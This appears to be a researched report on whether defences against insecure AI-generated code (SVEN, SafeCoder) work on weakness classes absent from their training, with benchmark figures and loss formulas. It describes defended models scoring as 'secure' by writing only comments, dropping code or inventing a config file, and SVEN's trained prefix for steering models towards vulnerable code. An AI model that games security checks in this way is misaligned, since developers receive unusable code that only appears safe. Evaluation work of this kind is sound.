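# Whether defences against insecure code generation work on vulnerability classes absent from their training data

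## Weakness classes, defences and the held-out test

When language models write code, it often has security flaws. Researchers have built many defences against this, most of which learn from examples of a few kinds of flaw. A model that has learned to avoid SQL injection by using parameterised queries instead of string concatenation has not thereby learned to avoid unsafe deserialisation, because the two flaws need different fixes. SQL injection becomes possible when a program pastes a user's text into a database command, because an attacker can then type text that the database runs as part of the command. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the text separately. Unsafe deserialisation occurs when a program rebuilds objects from stored bytes in a format, such as Python's pickle, that allows those bytes to name code to run on loading. The fix is to use another format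 or another loading function.

Both mistakes come from trusting outside input too much. A defence that trains a model to handle outside input safely in general might prevent both, but one that changes only how the model writes database calls would prevent just one. Developers need to know which effect a defence has, because no training set covers every kind of flaw their software can have.

Current models still write a lot of insecure code for defences to prevent. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) tested six leading coding agents on 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities, and the best produced code that both worked and was secure 25% of the time. (Alibaba's Qwen team supplied computing power and models for the work.) Ilya Kabanov found something similar in a July 2026 study paid for by the security company Checkmarx. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working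 code, not secure code*, 83% to 95% of answers in that study worked, but only 24% to 36% worked and were free of the intended flaw. Results vary greatly with the choice of tasks and the kind of flaw. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports a score of 86.7% for Anthropic's Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, on a set of 48 tasks. Vonk (2026) reports in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* that when the security vendor Veracode tested 18 models in October, they passed 83.7% of the SQL injection tasks and 18% of the cross-site scripting tasks.

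### Numbers for kinds of flaw

Security researchers label flaws with numbers from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. SQL injection is CWE-89, and deserialisation of untrusted data is CWE-502. Each numbered entry is a weakness class, meaning a type of mistake rather than one bug in one product. He and Vechev (2023) put the number of categories at more than 400 in *Large Language Models for Code*. A trained class appears in the data used to build a given defence, and a held-out class does not.

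The entries form a hierarchy, with narrower entries beneath broader ones. CWE-119 covers any operation outside the bounds of a memory buffer, the block of memory that a program sets aside for data. Its children include CWE-125, reading outside the buffer, and CWE-787, writing outside it. Two CWE numbers can therefore refer to a general fault and a special case of it.

### Training a model and guiding its decoding

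A language model writes a program one token at a time, a token being a word, a symbol or a fragment of a word. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities: a token with logit z gets exp(z) divided by the sum of that quantity over the whole vocabulary. A decoding procedure then picks a token, adds it to the text, and the model scores the vocabulary afresh. The probability of a complete program of N tokens is the product of the steps:

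P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_N | x₁, …, x_{N−1})

A security flaw often depends on only a few of these steps. Suppose a model is partway through a Python program and about to write a database query, with only two likely next tokens. One, with probability 0.6, begins a string with the user's text pasted in. The other, with probability 0.4, begins a parameterised query. If the decoding procedure samples from these probabilities, about six programs in ten will be open to SQL injection, however well the model writes the other few hundred tokens.

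A defence can intervene here in two ways. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, changes the model's weights, so for the same half-written program the probability of the safer token might rise from 0.4 to 0.9. Guided decoding leaves the weights unchanged and alters the token scores or the choice of token. Adding 2 to the safer token's logit multiplies its odds by about 7.4 and raises its probability from 0.4 to 0.83, while forbidding the other token raises it to 1. Wang, Das and colleagues (2026) point out in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* that training needs data and computing time once, whereas a decoding method does extra work every time the model generates output.

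Both routes have the same difficulty with held-out classes. Adding 2 to a logit requires knowing, at that step, which token is safer. Some decoding defences get this knowledge from a helper model trained on labelled code, so they have trained and held-out classes just as a fine-tuned model does. Constrained decoding uses hand-written rules instead, so whether it works on a class depends on whether someone has written a rule for that class.

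The labelled code usually comes in pairs of programs, one secure and one vulnerable, that do the same task and differ only in the lines that create or remove a flaw. He and Vechev give an example from a real repair on GitHub, in which a short Python function fetches some content and converts it into a web page. The vulnerable version converts the content as is, so a malicious script inside it would reach the visitor's browser. The secure version first passes the content to `markupsafe.escape`, which makes any script harmless.

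The two programs in such a pair share their purpose, their variable names and most of their tokens, so training can concentrate on the part that decides security. Here that part is a call to one escaping function, which is useless against a buffer overflow. Training on pairs may therefore teach a model this particular repair without teaching it a general idea of security.

### Four ways to count a secure program

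Until 2024, most researchers tested whether a defended model's code was secure on one set of tasks and whether it worked on another. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced CodeGuard+, a benchmark that tests both on the same program. Its 91 prompts cover 34 weakness classes in Python and C/C++. The team adapted 31 prompts from an early study of GitHub Copilot and 60 from SecurityEval, rewriting prompts so that a machine could check the results. For example, they replaced a MySQL server with a local SQLite file so that a unit test could run the program and check whether it deleted the right row.

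These unit tests check only whether a program works, so an insecure program can pass them. CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, separately checks the code for security flaws without running it.

These two checks produce four rates, which can give very different results. Suppose a base model writes 100 programs, of which 80 pass the functional tests and 60 of those 80 are secure. A defended model also writes 100, of which 40 pass and 38 of those 40 are secure. One of the rates also depends on the programs that fail the tests, so assume that all the programs compile and that the analyser flags eight of the base model's 20 failing programs and none of the defended model's 60.

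| Rate | What it measures | Base | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional rate (pass@1) | Share of all programs that pass the functional tests | 80% | 40% |
| Secure-and-functional rate (sec-pass@1) | Share of all programs that pass the tests and are free of the target flaw | 60% | 38% |
| Conditional security rate (sec@1pass) | Among programs that pass the tests, share free of the target flaw | 75% | 95% |
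| Raw security rate (SVEN-SR) | Among programs that parse or compile, share that the analyser does not flag | 72% | 98% |

The conditional rate rises from 75% to 95% and the raw rate from 72% to 98%, but the secure-and-functional rate falls from 60% to 38%. A developer who asks for one program is therefore much less likely to get one that is both usable and safe. The secure-and-functional rate is the main measure here because it reflects this loss.

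Real defences have produced gaps of this kind. Fu and colleagues give an example in which a defended model wrote only comments after the prompt. The program does nothing, but it counts as a success in the raw rate because it contains no vulnerability. On their benchmark, one defended model had a raw security rate of 71.9% and a secure-and-functional rate of 29.1%.

The secure-and-functional rate can also mislead, because it rises when a model only gets better at passing tests. A third model with 100 working programs, 75 of them secure, would score 75% against the base model's 60%, but its conditional rate would still be 75%. The gain would come from writing more programs that work, with no increase in the share of them that are secure. Comparing both rates shows whether a model has improved in functionality or security.

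Comparing papers requires knowing how each calculates its rates. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. If c of n sampled programs pass, this chance is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C counts combinations. For pass@1, the formula reduces to c/n, which researchers average over tasks. Fu and colleagues also define the conditional rate as an average over tasks, with a zero for any task on which no program works. However, the conditional rates that Wang and colleagues report match the average secure-and-functional rate divided by the average functional rate. The raw rate varies more, because Fu and colleagues drop duplicate programs and Wang and colleagues keep them. A model that writes the same vulnerable program nine times and a secure one once would score 50% under Fu and colleagues' definition and 10% under Wang and colleagues'.

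### Nine trained classes and twelve held-out scenarios

The usual held-out test comes from He and Vechev, who trained their defence, SVEN, on pairs from nine weakness classes and also tested it on classes absent from its training data. Wang and colleagues use a version of this test with tasks from CodeGuard+. Their training data, adapted from SVEN's, contain 803 pairs, 380 in Python and 423 in C/C++.

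| Class | Name | What goes wrong | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-22 | Path traversal | A user-supplied file name leads outside the permitted folder | Trained |
| CWE-78 | OS command injection | User text runs as part of an operating-system command | Trained |
| CWE-79 | Cross-site scripting | User text runs as a script in a visitor's browser | Trained |
| CWE-89 | SQL injection | User text runs as part of a database command | Trained |
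| CWE-125 | Out-of-bounds read | The program reads outside a buffer | Trained |
| CWE-190 | Integer overflow | A number passes the largest value its type can hold | Trained |
| CWE-416 | Use after free | The program uses memory it has already released | Trained |
| CWE-476 | Null pointer dereference | The program follows a pointer that leads nowhere | Trained |
| CWE-787 | Out-of-bounds write | The program writes outside a buffer | Trained |
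| CWE-20 | Improper input validation | The program accepts input without checking it | Held-out |
| CWE-119 | Buffer overflow | The program reads or writes outside a buffer | Held-out |
| CWE-502 | Deserialisation of untrusted data | Loading stored bytes can run an attacker's code | Held-out |
| CWE-732 | Incorrect permission | Other users can read or change a sensitive file | Held-out |

Each of the four held-out classes has three scenarios. A scenario is one programming task with its unit tests and CodeQL check. In the CWE-502 tasks, the program must recover a temperature, a field or a price from data that a user has sent. In the CWE-732 tasks, it must produce a configuration file with suitable access rights. Fu and colleagues list only two prompts for CWE-732, so the third was presumably added later. The model writes 100 programs for each of the 12 scenarios, for a total of 1,200.

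The test has 12 scenarios, so each contributes a twelfth of the average, or 8.3 percentage points, however many programs the model writes for it. Extra samples measure the model's behaviour on that one task more precisely, but they add no information about other tasks. Wang and colleagues also use a temperature of 0.1, which makes the model choose its most likely token almost every time, so the 100 programs for a scenario tend to resemble one another and to succeed or fail together. Their method scores 91.7% on one model, which matches 11 out of 12.

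Suppose a model succeeds completely on eight scenarios and fails completely on four. Its rate is 66.7%, and if the 12 scenarios are treated as a sample of possible tasks, the standard error is about 14 points. Comparing two defences on the same 12 scenarios removes some of this noise, because differences in scenario difficulty affect both. Still, a lead of eight points may come from a single scenario, and any conclusion about deserialisation alone is based on three short Python programs.

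The other weakness is that CWE-119, though held out, is the parent of the trained classes CWE-125 and CWE-787, and its scenarios resemble theirs. In one CWE-119 scenario, the program must return the value at an array index that the user chooses. A CWE-125 scenario is the same, except that the program must return −1 when the index is out of bounds. Another CWE-119 scenario copies a string into a buffer, while a CWE-787 scenario copies one chunk of memory into another. When Fu and colleagues wrote security rules for their prompts, they used one rule, a check that the index is at least zero and less than the array's size, for prompts from all three classes. A defence that has learned this check from out-of-bounds reads can apply it under CWE-119 without generalising to a new kind of weakness. Three of the 12 scenarios, a quarter of the score, are of this kind.

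A fourth scenario, for CWE-20, may also overlap with a trained class. It asks for a web response that contains the user's input, which closely resembles cross-site scripting. The six scenarios for CWE-502 and CWE-732 are the most likely to be new, so separate scores for each class are much more informative than the average over all 12 scenarios.

A class held out from one defence's training data may appear in another's. Wang and colleagues note that the training data of two rival defences, SafeCoder and SCoDE, include examples of CWE-119, CWE-502 and CWE-732, so most of the test covers classes those two have already seen. "Held-out" also refers only to the data used to train the defence. The underlying models were trained on enormous amounts of public code, including safe loading functions, so a defence that succeeds on a held-out class may be drawing out knowledge the model already had.

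The undefended models' scores suggest that they did have it. On the held-out scenarios, 88% to 92% of the working programs from Qwen2.5-Coder (at two sizes) and the smaller DeepSeek-Coder were free of the target flaw without any defence. On the trained classes, the range for the same three models was 70% to 75%. A defence therefore has little room to make working code safer on the held-out scenarios, and most of a large gain there would have to come from programs that previously failed their functional tests.

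### What the analysers miss

All these security figures depend on CodeQL, and two audits give reasons to distrust a single analyser. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025; originally titled *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*) tested four defences on two collections of more than 1,000 Python tasks each. CodeQL rated nearly 100% of the programs secure, including those from undefended models, so no defence could show an improvement. For one defended model, CodeQL rated 98.8% of the programs secure, while two other static analysers, Bearer and Bandit, rated 65.4% and 74.8% secure.

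To check which tool was more accurate, the team inspected a sample of programs by hand and confirmed flaws in 21 of them. CodeQL had caught two, Bandit three and Bearer nine. Two language models acting as judges caught 20 and 21, but they also wrongly flagged 18 and 21 of the 21 clean programs. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites a similar result from an older comparison by the creators of SecurityEval, the source of 60 of CodeGuard+'s 91 prompts. CodeQL found the target flaw in 18.5% of Copilot's programs, while manual inspection found it in 73.8%.

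Neither result applies directly to the held-out test. Dai and colleagues ran the analysers on broad collections of tasks, whereas CodeGuard+ pairs each scenario with a query for one expected flaw and includes only prompts whose flaw a tool could check automatically. CodeQL should do better on CodeGuard+, but nobody has done a comparable manual check to establish how much better for each class.

The same audit found that, on one of the collections, the defences broke an average of 42% of the programs that had been both secure and functional. The researchers also read through programs that had gone from insecure but working to secure but broken. The defended model had left out the vulnerable code in 60% of these cases for SafeCoder, 75% for SVEN and 92% for PromSec, a defence that repeatedly rewrites the prompt.

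In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) ran three of the same defences on Python tasks whose unit tests check both that the program works and that it doesn't contain the flaw. The shares below are out of all the programs they requested with ordinary prompts.

| Defence | Secure according to CodeQL | Secure and working according to unit tests | Non-functional |
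|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 5.8% | 46.0% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 3.0% | 37.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 13.3% | 60.0% |

The share of programs that CodeQL marks as secure is between 7 and 22 times the share that a developer could safely use. Part of this gap arises because CodeQL doesn't check whether a program works. Researchers who report its results as if they described usable code are wrong to do so.

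The exact percentages are uncertain. Tessa and colleagues also apply a stricter rule, under which a program must satisfy two static analysers, a language-model judge and the unit tests, yet the shares under that rule are higher, at 7.0%, 10.2% and 15.5%. If both sets of figures describe the same programs, this must be an error, because adding conditions can only shrink a group. The comparison also leaves out undefended models, and the models used with SVEN and SafeCoder were small and already old, so some of the failures probably reflect weak programming rather than damage from the defence. Neither problem is large enough to explain the gap between the share of programs that pass CodeQL and the share that are both secure and working.

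When an analyser misses flaws in held-out classes, its results can hide a real difference between models or show a false improvement. A query that misses most deserialisation flaws would give both the base model and the defended model scores near 100%, hiding any difference between them. If a defence moved a model from a version of the flaw that CodeQL recognises to one that it doesn't, the held-out score would rise even though the code was just as dangerous.

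## SVEN: prefixes trained on nine classes

SVEN was the first widely used defence to learn security from programs paired with their repaired versions. He and Vechev, of ETH Zurich, published it in 2023 and ran most of their experiments on CodeGen, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters. CodeGen was weak by current standards, solving 14.0% of HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems, at the first attempt. SVEN's scores are therefore a poor guide to how a defended model would perform today, but it is still useful to know which held-out classes improved and the likely reasons.

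### A prefix without words

When a language model reads a token, it computes a set of vectors called a hidden state. To predict the next token, it uses the hidden states of all the earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. He and Vechev add a few extra hidden states before the prompt that correspond to no text. For CodeGen, this prefix takes up eight positions and is about 0.1% of the model's size. Training adjusts only the prefix, not the model's weights. The model can use the prefix when predicting every later token, so the prefix can influence a whole program.

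Training produces two prefixes, one that steers the model towards secure code and one that steers it towards vulnerable code. A developer would use only the secure prefix, since the other is mainly for testing how insecure a model's code can be made. A single secure prefix covers all nine classes, so the developer doesn't have to know which flaw is likely in a given task. The same prefix stays attached when the likely flaw belongs to a held-out class.

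Unlike SVEN's trained prefixes, a comment before the prompt stating that the following code was secure gave no control over the security of the code CodeGen generated.

### What the training rewards

For each training program, the loss treats the tokens that the repair changed differently from the rest. Let m_t be 1 if token x_t belongs to the changed code and 0 if it doesn't. Write P_c for the probabilities the model assigns with the prefix that matches the program (the secure prefix for a secure program), P_¬c for those with the opposite prefix, and P_0 for those with no prefix. The three parts of the loss are then sums over the program's tokens:

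L_LM = −Σ m_t · log P_c(x_t)

L_CT = −Σ m_t · log [P_c(x_t) / (P_c(x_t) + P_¬c(x_t))]

L_KL = Σ (1 − m_t) · KL(P_c ‖ P_0)

The language-modelling term, L_LM, falls as the matching prefix makes the changed tokens more likely. In the web-page repair described earlier, minimising this term trains the secure prefix to raise the probability of `markupsafe.escape`. The contrastive term, L_CT, falls as the matching prefix makes those tokens more likely relative to the other prefix. If both prefixes give `escape` a probability of 0.4, the term is 0.69 for that token. If the vulnerable prefix instead gives it 0.1, the term falls to 0.22.

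The contrastive term depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it would not be enough alone. Probabilities of 0.004 and 0.001 also give 0.22, but a model with those probabilities would almost never write the escaping call. The language-modelling term penalises such low probabilities, rising from 0.92 at a probability of 0.4 to 5.52 at 0.004.

The divergence term, L_KL, covers the unchanged code. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so this term penalises the prefix for altering the model's predictions on code that doesn't affect security. For CodeGen, the total loss is L_LM + 4·L_CT + 1.6·L_KL. He and Vechev found that a contrastive weight above 4 seriously damaged functionality, while a divergence weight above 1.6 limited the security gains.

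In secure programs, SVEN marks only the changed characters as relevant to security. In the vulnerable versions it marks whole lines, because many repairs only add code and leave no changed characters to mark. The prefixes controlled security less well when every token was treated as relevant.

This design gives little reason to expect protection on held-out classes. Training rewards the tokens that repaired the training programs and preserves the model's original behaviour on other tokens. He and Vechev describe the generalisation they found as surprising.

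### 803 repairs chosen by hand

The training pairs come from three existing collections of GitHub commits, all of which needed cleaning. VUDENC selects commits by keywords in their messages, and it included a change to a directory name as a path-traversal fix because the message contained "path" and "fix". CrossVul and Big-Vul start from public vulnerability records. Many of their commits mix a real fix with unrelated tidying, and some fixes make sense in only one project, such as a call to a function that exists only in the network tool tcpdump.

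He and Vechev read the commits for their target classes and kept 803 pairs. They included a class only if it was on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses, if they could find more than 40 repairs for it, and if a tool could check the results automatically. SQL injection supplies 204 of the pairs and integer overflow 43. Prefixes trained on all 15,207 uncleaned pairs from the same commits did worse on both security and functionality than prefixes trained on the 803 manually selected pairs.

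### Results on trained and held-out classes

He and Vechev measured security by sampling 25 programs per scenario, repeating this ten times, and checking the programs with CodeQL. The figures below are raw security rates for CodeGen, excluding duplicates and averaged over scenarios.

| Test | Scenarios | No prefix | Secure prefix | Vulnerable prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine trained classes | 18 | 59.1% | 92.3% | 36.8% |
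| Four held-out classes | 12 | 53.4% | 77.1% | 44.7% |
| Thirteen further held-out classes | 17 | 49.1% | 57.3% | 44.8% |

The secure prefix cut the share of insecure code by about 81% on the trained classes, 51% on four held-out classes and 16% on the other thirteen held-out classes. The vulnerable prefix also had less effect outside the trained classes, lowering the rate of secure code by 22.3 points on the trained classes but by only 8.7 and 4.3 points on the two held-out groups. Some of the training carried over, but how much depended heavily on which held-out classes the test included.

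The set of four differs slightly from the one Wang and colleagues later used. It includes hard-coded credentials (CWE-798), meaning passwords written into the program itself, instead of improper input validation.

| Held-out class | Tasks | Effect of the secure prefix |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-119, buffer overflow | Copy a string; index an array; read a command-line argument | Large gain on array indexing, little or none on the others |
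| CWE-502, deserialisation | Load a YAML file (three versions) | Large gain |
| CWE-732, incorrect permission | Save a configuration file; save a file with restricted access; set a secret file's permissions | A fall of 19.9 points on the restricted file, little or no gain on the others |
| CWE-798, hard-coded credentials | Check whether a user is a moderator (two versions); connect to a database | Large gain on one moderator check and on the database, little or none on the other |

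Six of the 12 scenarios therefore account for nearly all of the improvement. If the other scenarios barely changed, apart from the one that fell, those six rose by about 50 points each. The 77.1% average combines scenarios where the prefix worked very well with others where it had almost no effect.

The other thirteen classes have one or two Python scenarios each and include code injection, log injection, weak cryptography and careless error messages. He and Vechev report clear gains on a few tasks, such as hashing a password (CWE-327), filtering a tag out of HTML (CWE-116) and requesting a web address that depends on outside data (CWE-918). On the other tasks, the model was about as secure with the prefix as without it.

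The paper's claims became narrower between versions. The first version, which called the method svGen, said it generalised to held-out vulnerabilities. The published version claims only "generalizability to certain CWEs unseen during our training", and attributes the failures to a lack of relevant behaviour in the training data. An earlier draft also said the prefix improved CWE-798 as a whole, whereas the published text names only two of its three scenarios.

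The published version is still too generous in stating that the secure prefix does not reduce security on the classes where it fails to generalise, since the same section reports the fall of 19.9 points under CWE-732. Both can be true only if gains on the other two permission tasks offset the fall.

### Why some held-out classes improved

The gain on array indexing probably comes from a trained class, out-of-bounds reads (CWE-125). In the scenario for that class, undefended CodeGen often checked that an index was below the array's length but not that it was at least zero. With the secure prefix, it almost always checked both. The CWE-119 task requires the same check.

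None of the nine trained classes is closely related to deserialisation. Python's YAML library has a `load` function, which can be dangerous on untrusted data, and a `safe_load` function. The secure prefix made CodeGen more likely to choose `safe_load`. He and Vechev found no calls to `safe_load` in their training data, but they did find other functions whose names begin with `safe_`, and they consider this the likely reason for the gain.

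The prefix may have taught the model to favour function names that suggest safety, such as `safe_load`. That preference would help with new classes, but only where a library's designers chose a helpful name. Python's pickle module, for example, has no `safe_load`. All three CWE-502 scenarios use YAML, so the experiment could not distinguish a preference for certain names from an understanding of deserialisation.

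The vulnerable prefix offers some support for this account. It made code clearly less secure on array indexing and on two of the three YAML tasks, where the training data contained a similar check or a similar name. It had little effect on the other held-out tasks in the set of four.

For hard-coded credentials, the paper prints an example of each behaviour. Undefended CodeGen compares the user's name and password with the word "admin". With the secure prefix, it opens a file called `/home/pi/mod.yaml` and looks the password up there. This gives CodeQL nothing to flag, but the prompt doesn't mention this file, and the program would crash on a computer without it. The prompt as printed also contains a mistake (square brackets where Python needs round ones) that would stop either program before it reached the password check. Both programs still parse, so both count towards the raw security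 rate.

### When the programs have to work

He and Vechev tested functionality on HumanEval, whose problems are unrelated to security. The secure prefix lowered the share solved at the first attempt from 14.0% to 11.7%, a loss of about one solved problem in six, though they describe the two results as a close match. HumanEval also could not show whether the prefix was breaking the database queries and web pages on which it appeared to improve security.

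Fu and colleagues tested this in 2024, using the prefix released with SVEN for CodeGen. Across all 91 CodeGuard+ prompts, the prefix lowered the functional rate from 49.9% to 43.0%. The raw rate rose by 18.3 points to 71.9%, but the secure-and-functional rate rose by only 3.1 points to 29.1%, which is the gap mentioned earlier. The conditional rate rose from 40.9% to 51.8%, so the prefix made working programs safer.

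SVEN did worse than no defence on some of the trained classes. On 11 of the 33 prompts from those classes, it had a lower secure-and-functional rate than plain CodeGen even though its raw rate was as high or higher. On a cross-site scripting task, the raw rate rose from 22.8% to 100% while the secure-and-functional rate fell from 18% to 4%.

The largest reversal was on a SQL injection task that asks for a program to delete an email address from a database. In the original experiment, the prefix raised the raw rate on this task from 66% to 100%. When Fu and colleagues reworded the prompt so that they could run the generated programs, the secure-and-functional rate fell by 74 points. One program prevented injection by passing the email address as a separate parameter, but its query was just `SELECT?`, which does not delete anything.

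The same paper also reports results separately for trained and held-out classes, using a decoding method that keeps several candidate programs at once. With the prefix, the secure-and-functional rate was 51.1% on 33 prompts from trained classes and 27.9% on 58 prompts from 25 held-out classes. Fu and colleagues conclude that the defence does not generalise. The drop alone can't establish this, because the held-out prompts may be harder and the paper gives no matching figures for undefended CodeGen.

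However, their overall averages limit how large the gain on held-out prompts could be. With this decoding method, the prefix raised the secure-and-functional rate over all 91 prompts from 33.8% to 36.3%. Even if that whole gain had come from the 58 held-out prompts, their average would have risen by only four points. A larger rise would require the prefix to have done net harm on the classes it was trained for.

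The original held-out figures of 77.1% and 57.3% therefore do not estimate how often a developer would get usable, secure code. Replacing `load` with `safe_load` leaves an ordinary YAML program working, and so does adding a lower limit to an index check, so those gains would probably remain in a functional test. The credentials gain is much more doubtful, given the invented file.

The gains most likely to hold up are therefore the ones the training data best explain, where the test scenario shares a check or a naming style with the training examples. Password hashing is the most promising exception, since none of the nine trained classes concerns cryptography. The evidence for it comes from one scenario on one small model, and He and Vechev did not test whether the resulting programs worked.

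## SafeCoder: instruction tuning on 25 classes

SVEN's gains outside its nine trained classes were uneven, so a natural next step was to train on more classes. SafeCoder, from the same ETH Zurich group, trained on 25. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) reports large gains on those classes but almost none, on average, on ten classes absent from the training data.

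SafeCoder (He et al.) adds security to instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to answer requests instead of just continuing a text. Ordinary instruction tuning uses requests with good answers and makes each answer more probable. SafeCoder mixes in security examples, each with a request and two programs that fulfil it, one secure and one vulnerable. Each training step draws one example at random from the combined set. The model learns from the whole answer in an ordinary example, but only from the code that differs between the two programs in a security example.

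SafeCoder uses the ordinary examples, instead of SVEN's divergence term, to preserve the model's other abilities. The examples are 33,000 coding tasks for coding models and 18,000 chatbot conversations for general models. This worked fairly well, with StarCoder-1B solving 19.4% of HumanEval after SafeCoder training and 20.4% after ordinary instruction tuning alone.

### A lesson about one number

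One of the security examples asks for a Python function that generates a key for RSA, a widely used encryption method. The secure program calls `RSA.generate(bits=2048)` and the vulnerable one calls `RSA.generate(bits=1024)`, which makes a key too short to be safe (CWE-326, inadequate encryption strength). The rest of the code is identical.

Write i for the request, s for the secure program and v for the vulnerable one. As in SVEN's loss, m_t marks the changed tokens. The two security losses are:

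L_sec = −Σ m_t · log P(s_t | s_<t, i)

L_vul = −Σ m_t · log(1 − P(v_t | v_<t, i))

The likelihood loss, L_sec, works like SVEN's language-modelling term. The unlikelihood loss, L_vul, replaces the contrastive term and falls as the vulnerable tokens become less probable. Suppose each key size is a single token, and the model gives 2048 a probability of 0.4 and 1024 a probability of 0.5. L_sec is then 0.92 and L_vul is 0.69. If training moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.05, L_sec falls to 0.11 and L_vul to 0.05.

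All of this training signal comes from one number in one function call. A model can reduce both losses to nearly zero by learning to write 2048 after `bits=`, without learning why short keys are weak. Most examples involve longer changes, averaging about 9% of a program's tokens, but they also reward only the particular repair.

The results for CWE-326 show that training on a class can improve security in one language but not in others. SafeCoder's training data contain three CWE-326 examples in Python, three in Go and one in Java, and the test has one task in each language, all involving RSA keys. For StarCoder-1B, the share of secure programs rose from 83% to 100% in Python, fell from 54% to 24% in Go and stayed at 0% in Java.

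Restricting the losses to the changed tokens helps on trained classes. StarCoder-1B's raw security rate was 92.1% with both the masks and the unlikelihood loss, 79.9% without the masks, and 87.0% without the unlikelihood loss. He and colleagues did not run these comparisons on held-out classes, where a broader training signal might have had a different effect.

### 465 examples from 145 million commits

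SafeCoder replaced SVEN's manual selection with an automated search of more than 145 million GitHub commits. A first filter kept about 150,000 commits whose messages contained security keywords and whose changes covered at most 40 lines in two files. CodeQL then examined each project before and after the commit to confirm that the commit had removed a flaw.

Most candidates failed at this stage. CodeQL could analyse only 25,000 of the projects, and it confirmed a repair in 1,211 cases. The projects it couldn't analyse usually depended on missing libraries. Two classes were heavily over-represented. Rebalancing and cleaning left 465 examples, covering 23 classes and six programming languages. That is about one example for every 310,000 commits. GPT-4 wrote the request for each example.

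Many classes still had few training examples. Incorrect permission (CWE-732) had one, and two other classes had two each. To give these classes more weight in training, He and colleagues duplicated examples until every combination of class and language had at least 20, or 40 for general-purpose models. The duplicates repeat the same repairs, so they don't show the model any other way to make or fix the mistake.

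Adding SVEN's 803 pairs brought the total to 1,268 examples in 25 classes. SVEN's pairs make up nearly two thirds of the examples, but most of the variety comes from the new data.

CodeQL both selected the new training examples and graded the test programs, and many of the test tasks are adapted from examples in CodeQL's own repository. Part of the gain on trained classes may therefore come from learning to satisfy CodeQL's queries, which would not carry over to a class with different queries.

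### Large gains on trained classes only

The test on trained classes has 60 scenarios and the held-out test has 15. He et al. sampled 100 programs per scenario and measured the raw security rate. The table compares ordinary instruction tuning with SafeCoder for the four models evaluated on both tests.

| Model | Trained, ordinary tuning | Trained, SafeCoder | Held-out, ordinary tuning | Held-out, SafeCoder |
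|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 62.9% | 92.1% | 61.4% | 57.4% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 66.6% | 91.2% | 49.3% | 50.4% |
| Phi-2-2.7B | 69.9% | 90.9% | 63.3% | 62.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 89.6% | 57.7% | 67.4% |

The average gain is 25.3 points on the trained classes and 1.6 points on the held-out ones. The ordinary models wrote insecure code on the held-out tasks in 37% to 51% of cases, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain the difference.

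Only one of the CodeGuard+ test's four classes, improper input validation (CWE-20), is among the ten held-out classes, because SafeCoder's training data include the other three. He and colleagues took all 15 tasks, which are in Python, from the SVEN experiments.

| Held-out class | Name | Task |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-20 | Improper input validation | Check a web address and redirect to it (two versions) |
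| CWE-94 | Code injection | Run code using outside data |
| CWE-117 | Log injection | Write outside data to a log |
| CWE-209 | Revealing error message | Obtain the details of an error |
| CWE-215 | Sensitive data in debugging code | Start a web application |
| CWE-312 | Unencrypted storage of sensitive data | Put a password in a cookie |
| CWE-643 | XPath injection | Query an XML document |
| CWE-777 | Regular expression without anchors | Use a pattern from outside (two versions) |
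| CWE-798 | Hard-coded credentials | Check for a moderator (two versions); connect to a database |
| CWE-918 | Server-side request forgery | Request a web address from outside data (two versions) |

Mistral-7B is the exception, with a gain of 9.7 points. On 15 scenarios, that equals about one and a half going from completely insecure to completely secure, and the paper gives no range across repeated training runs. The training setup doesn't suggest an explanation. Phi-2 learned from the same chatbot conversations as Mistral, and CodeLlama was trained with the same lightweight method, LoRA, but neither improved much. Llama2-7B shares both features with Mistral and would have been the most useful comparison, but the paper reports no held-out result for it.

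### What SVEN's data could do alone

Jingxuan He and colleagues also trained SafeCoder without the 465 new examples, leaving only SVEN's nine classes. Across all 60 scenarios, StarCoder-1B's raw security rate was 74.1% without those examples and 92.1% with them. Phi-2's rate without them was 69.2%, slightly below its 69.9% with no security training.

The paper lists StarCoder-1B's score on every scenario, so this ablation can serve as a second held-out test. Sixteen of the classes are absent from SVEN's data but present in the new examples, which means that the same tasks count as held-out in one training run and trained in another. Averaging the published scores gives these rates:

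| Scenarios | No security data | SVEN's data | All data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN's nine classes, in Python and C (18) | 72% | 89% | 96% |
| Four of those classes, in other languages (12) | 33% | 63% | 92% |
| Sixteen other classes (30) | 67% | 68% | 87% |

Training on SVEN's data raised security by 30 points for the weakness classes it covers in languages it doesn't contain, but by only one point for the sixteen other classes. Protection in the new languages was still erratic. With SVEN's data alone, StarCoder-1B avoided path traversal every time in JavaScript but never in Ruby or Java.

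A few of the sixteen classes improved. On the CWE-119 array-indexing task, which needs the same bounds check as a trained class, training on SVEN's data raised the rate from 57% to 79%.

The deserialisation results cast doubt on another of SVEN's held-out successes. Before any instruction tuning, StarCoder-1B loaded YAML safely in about 31% of programs. Ordinary instruction tuning, with no security examples, raised this to 100% on all three Python tasks. The model must already have been able to use the safe function, and general training on coding requests was enough to make it do so consistently. A held-out gain on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a general principle from a defence.

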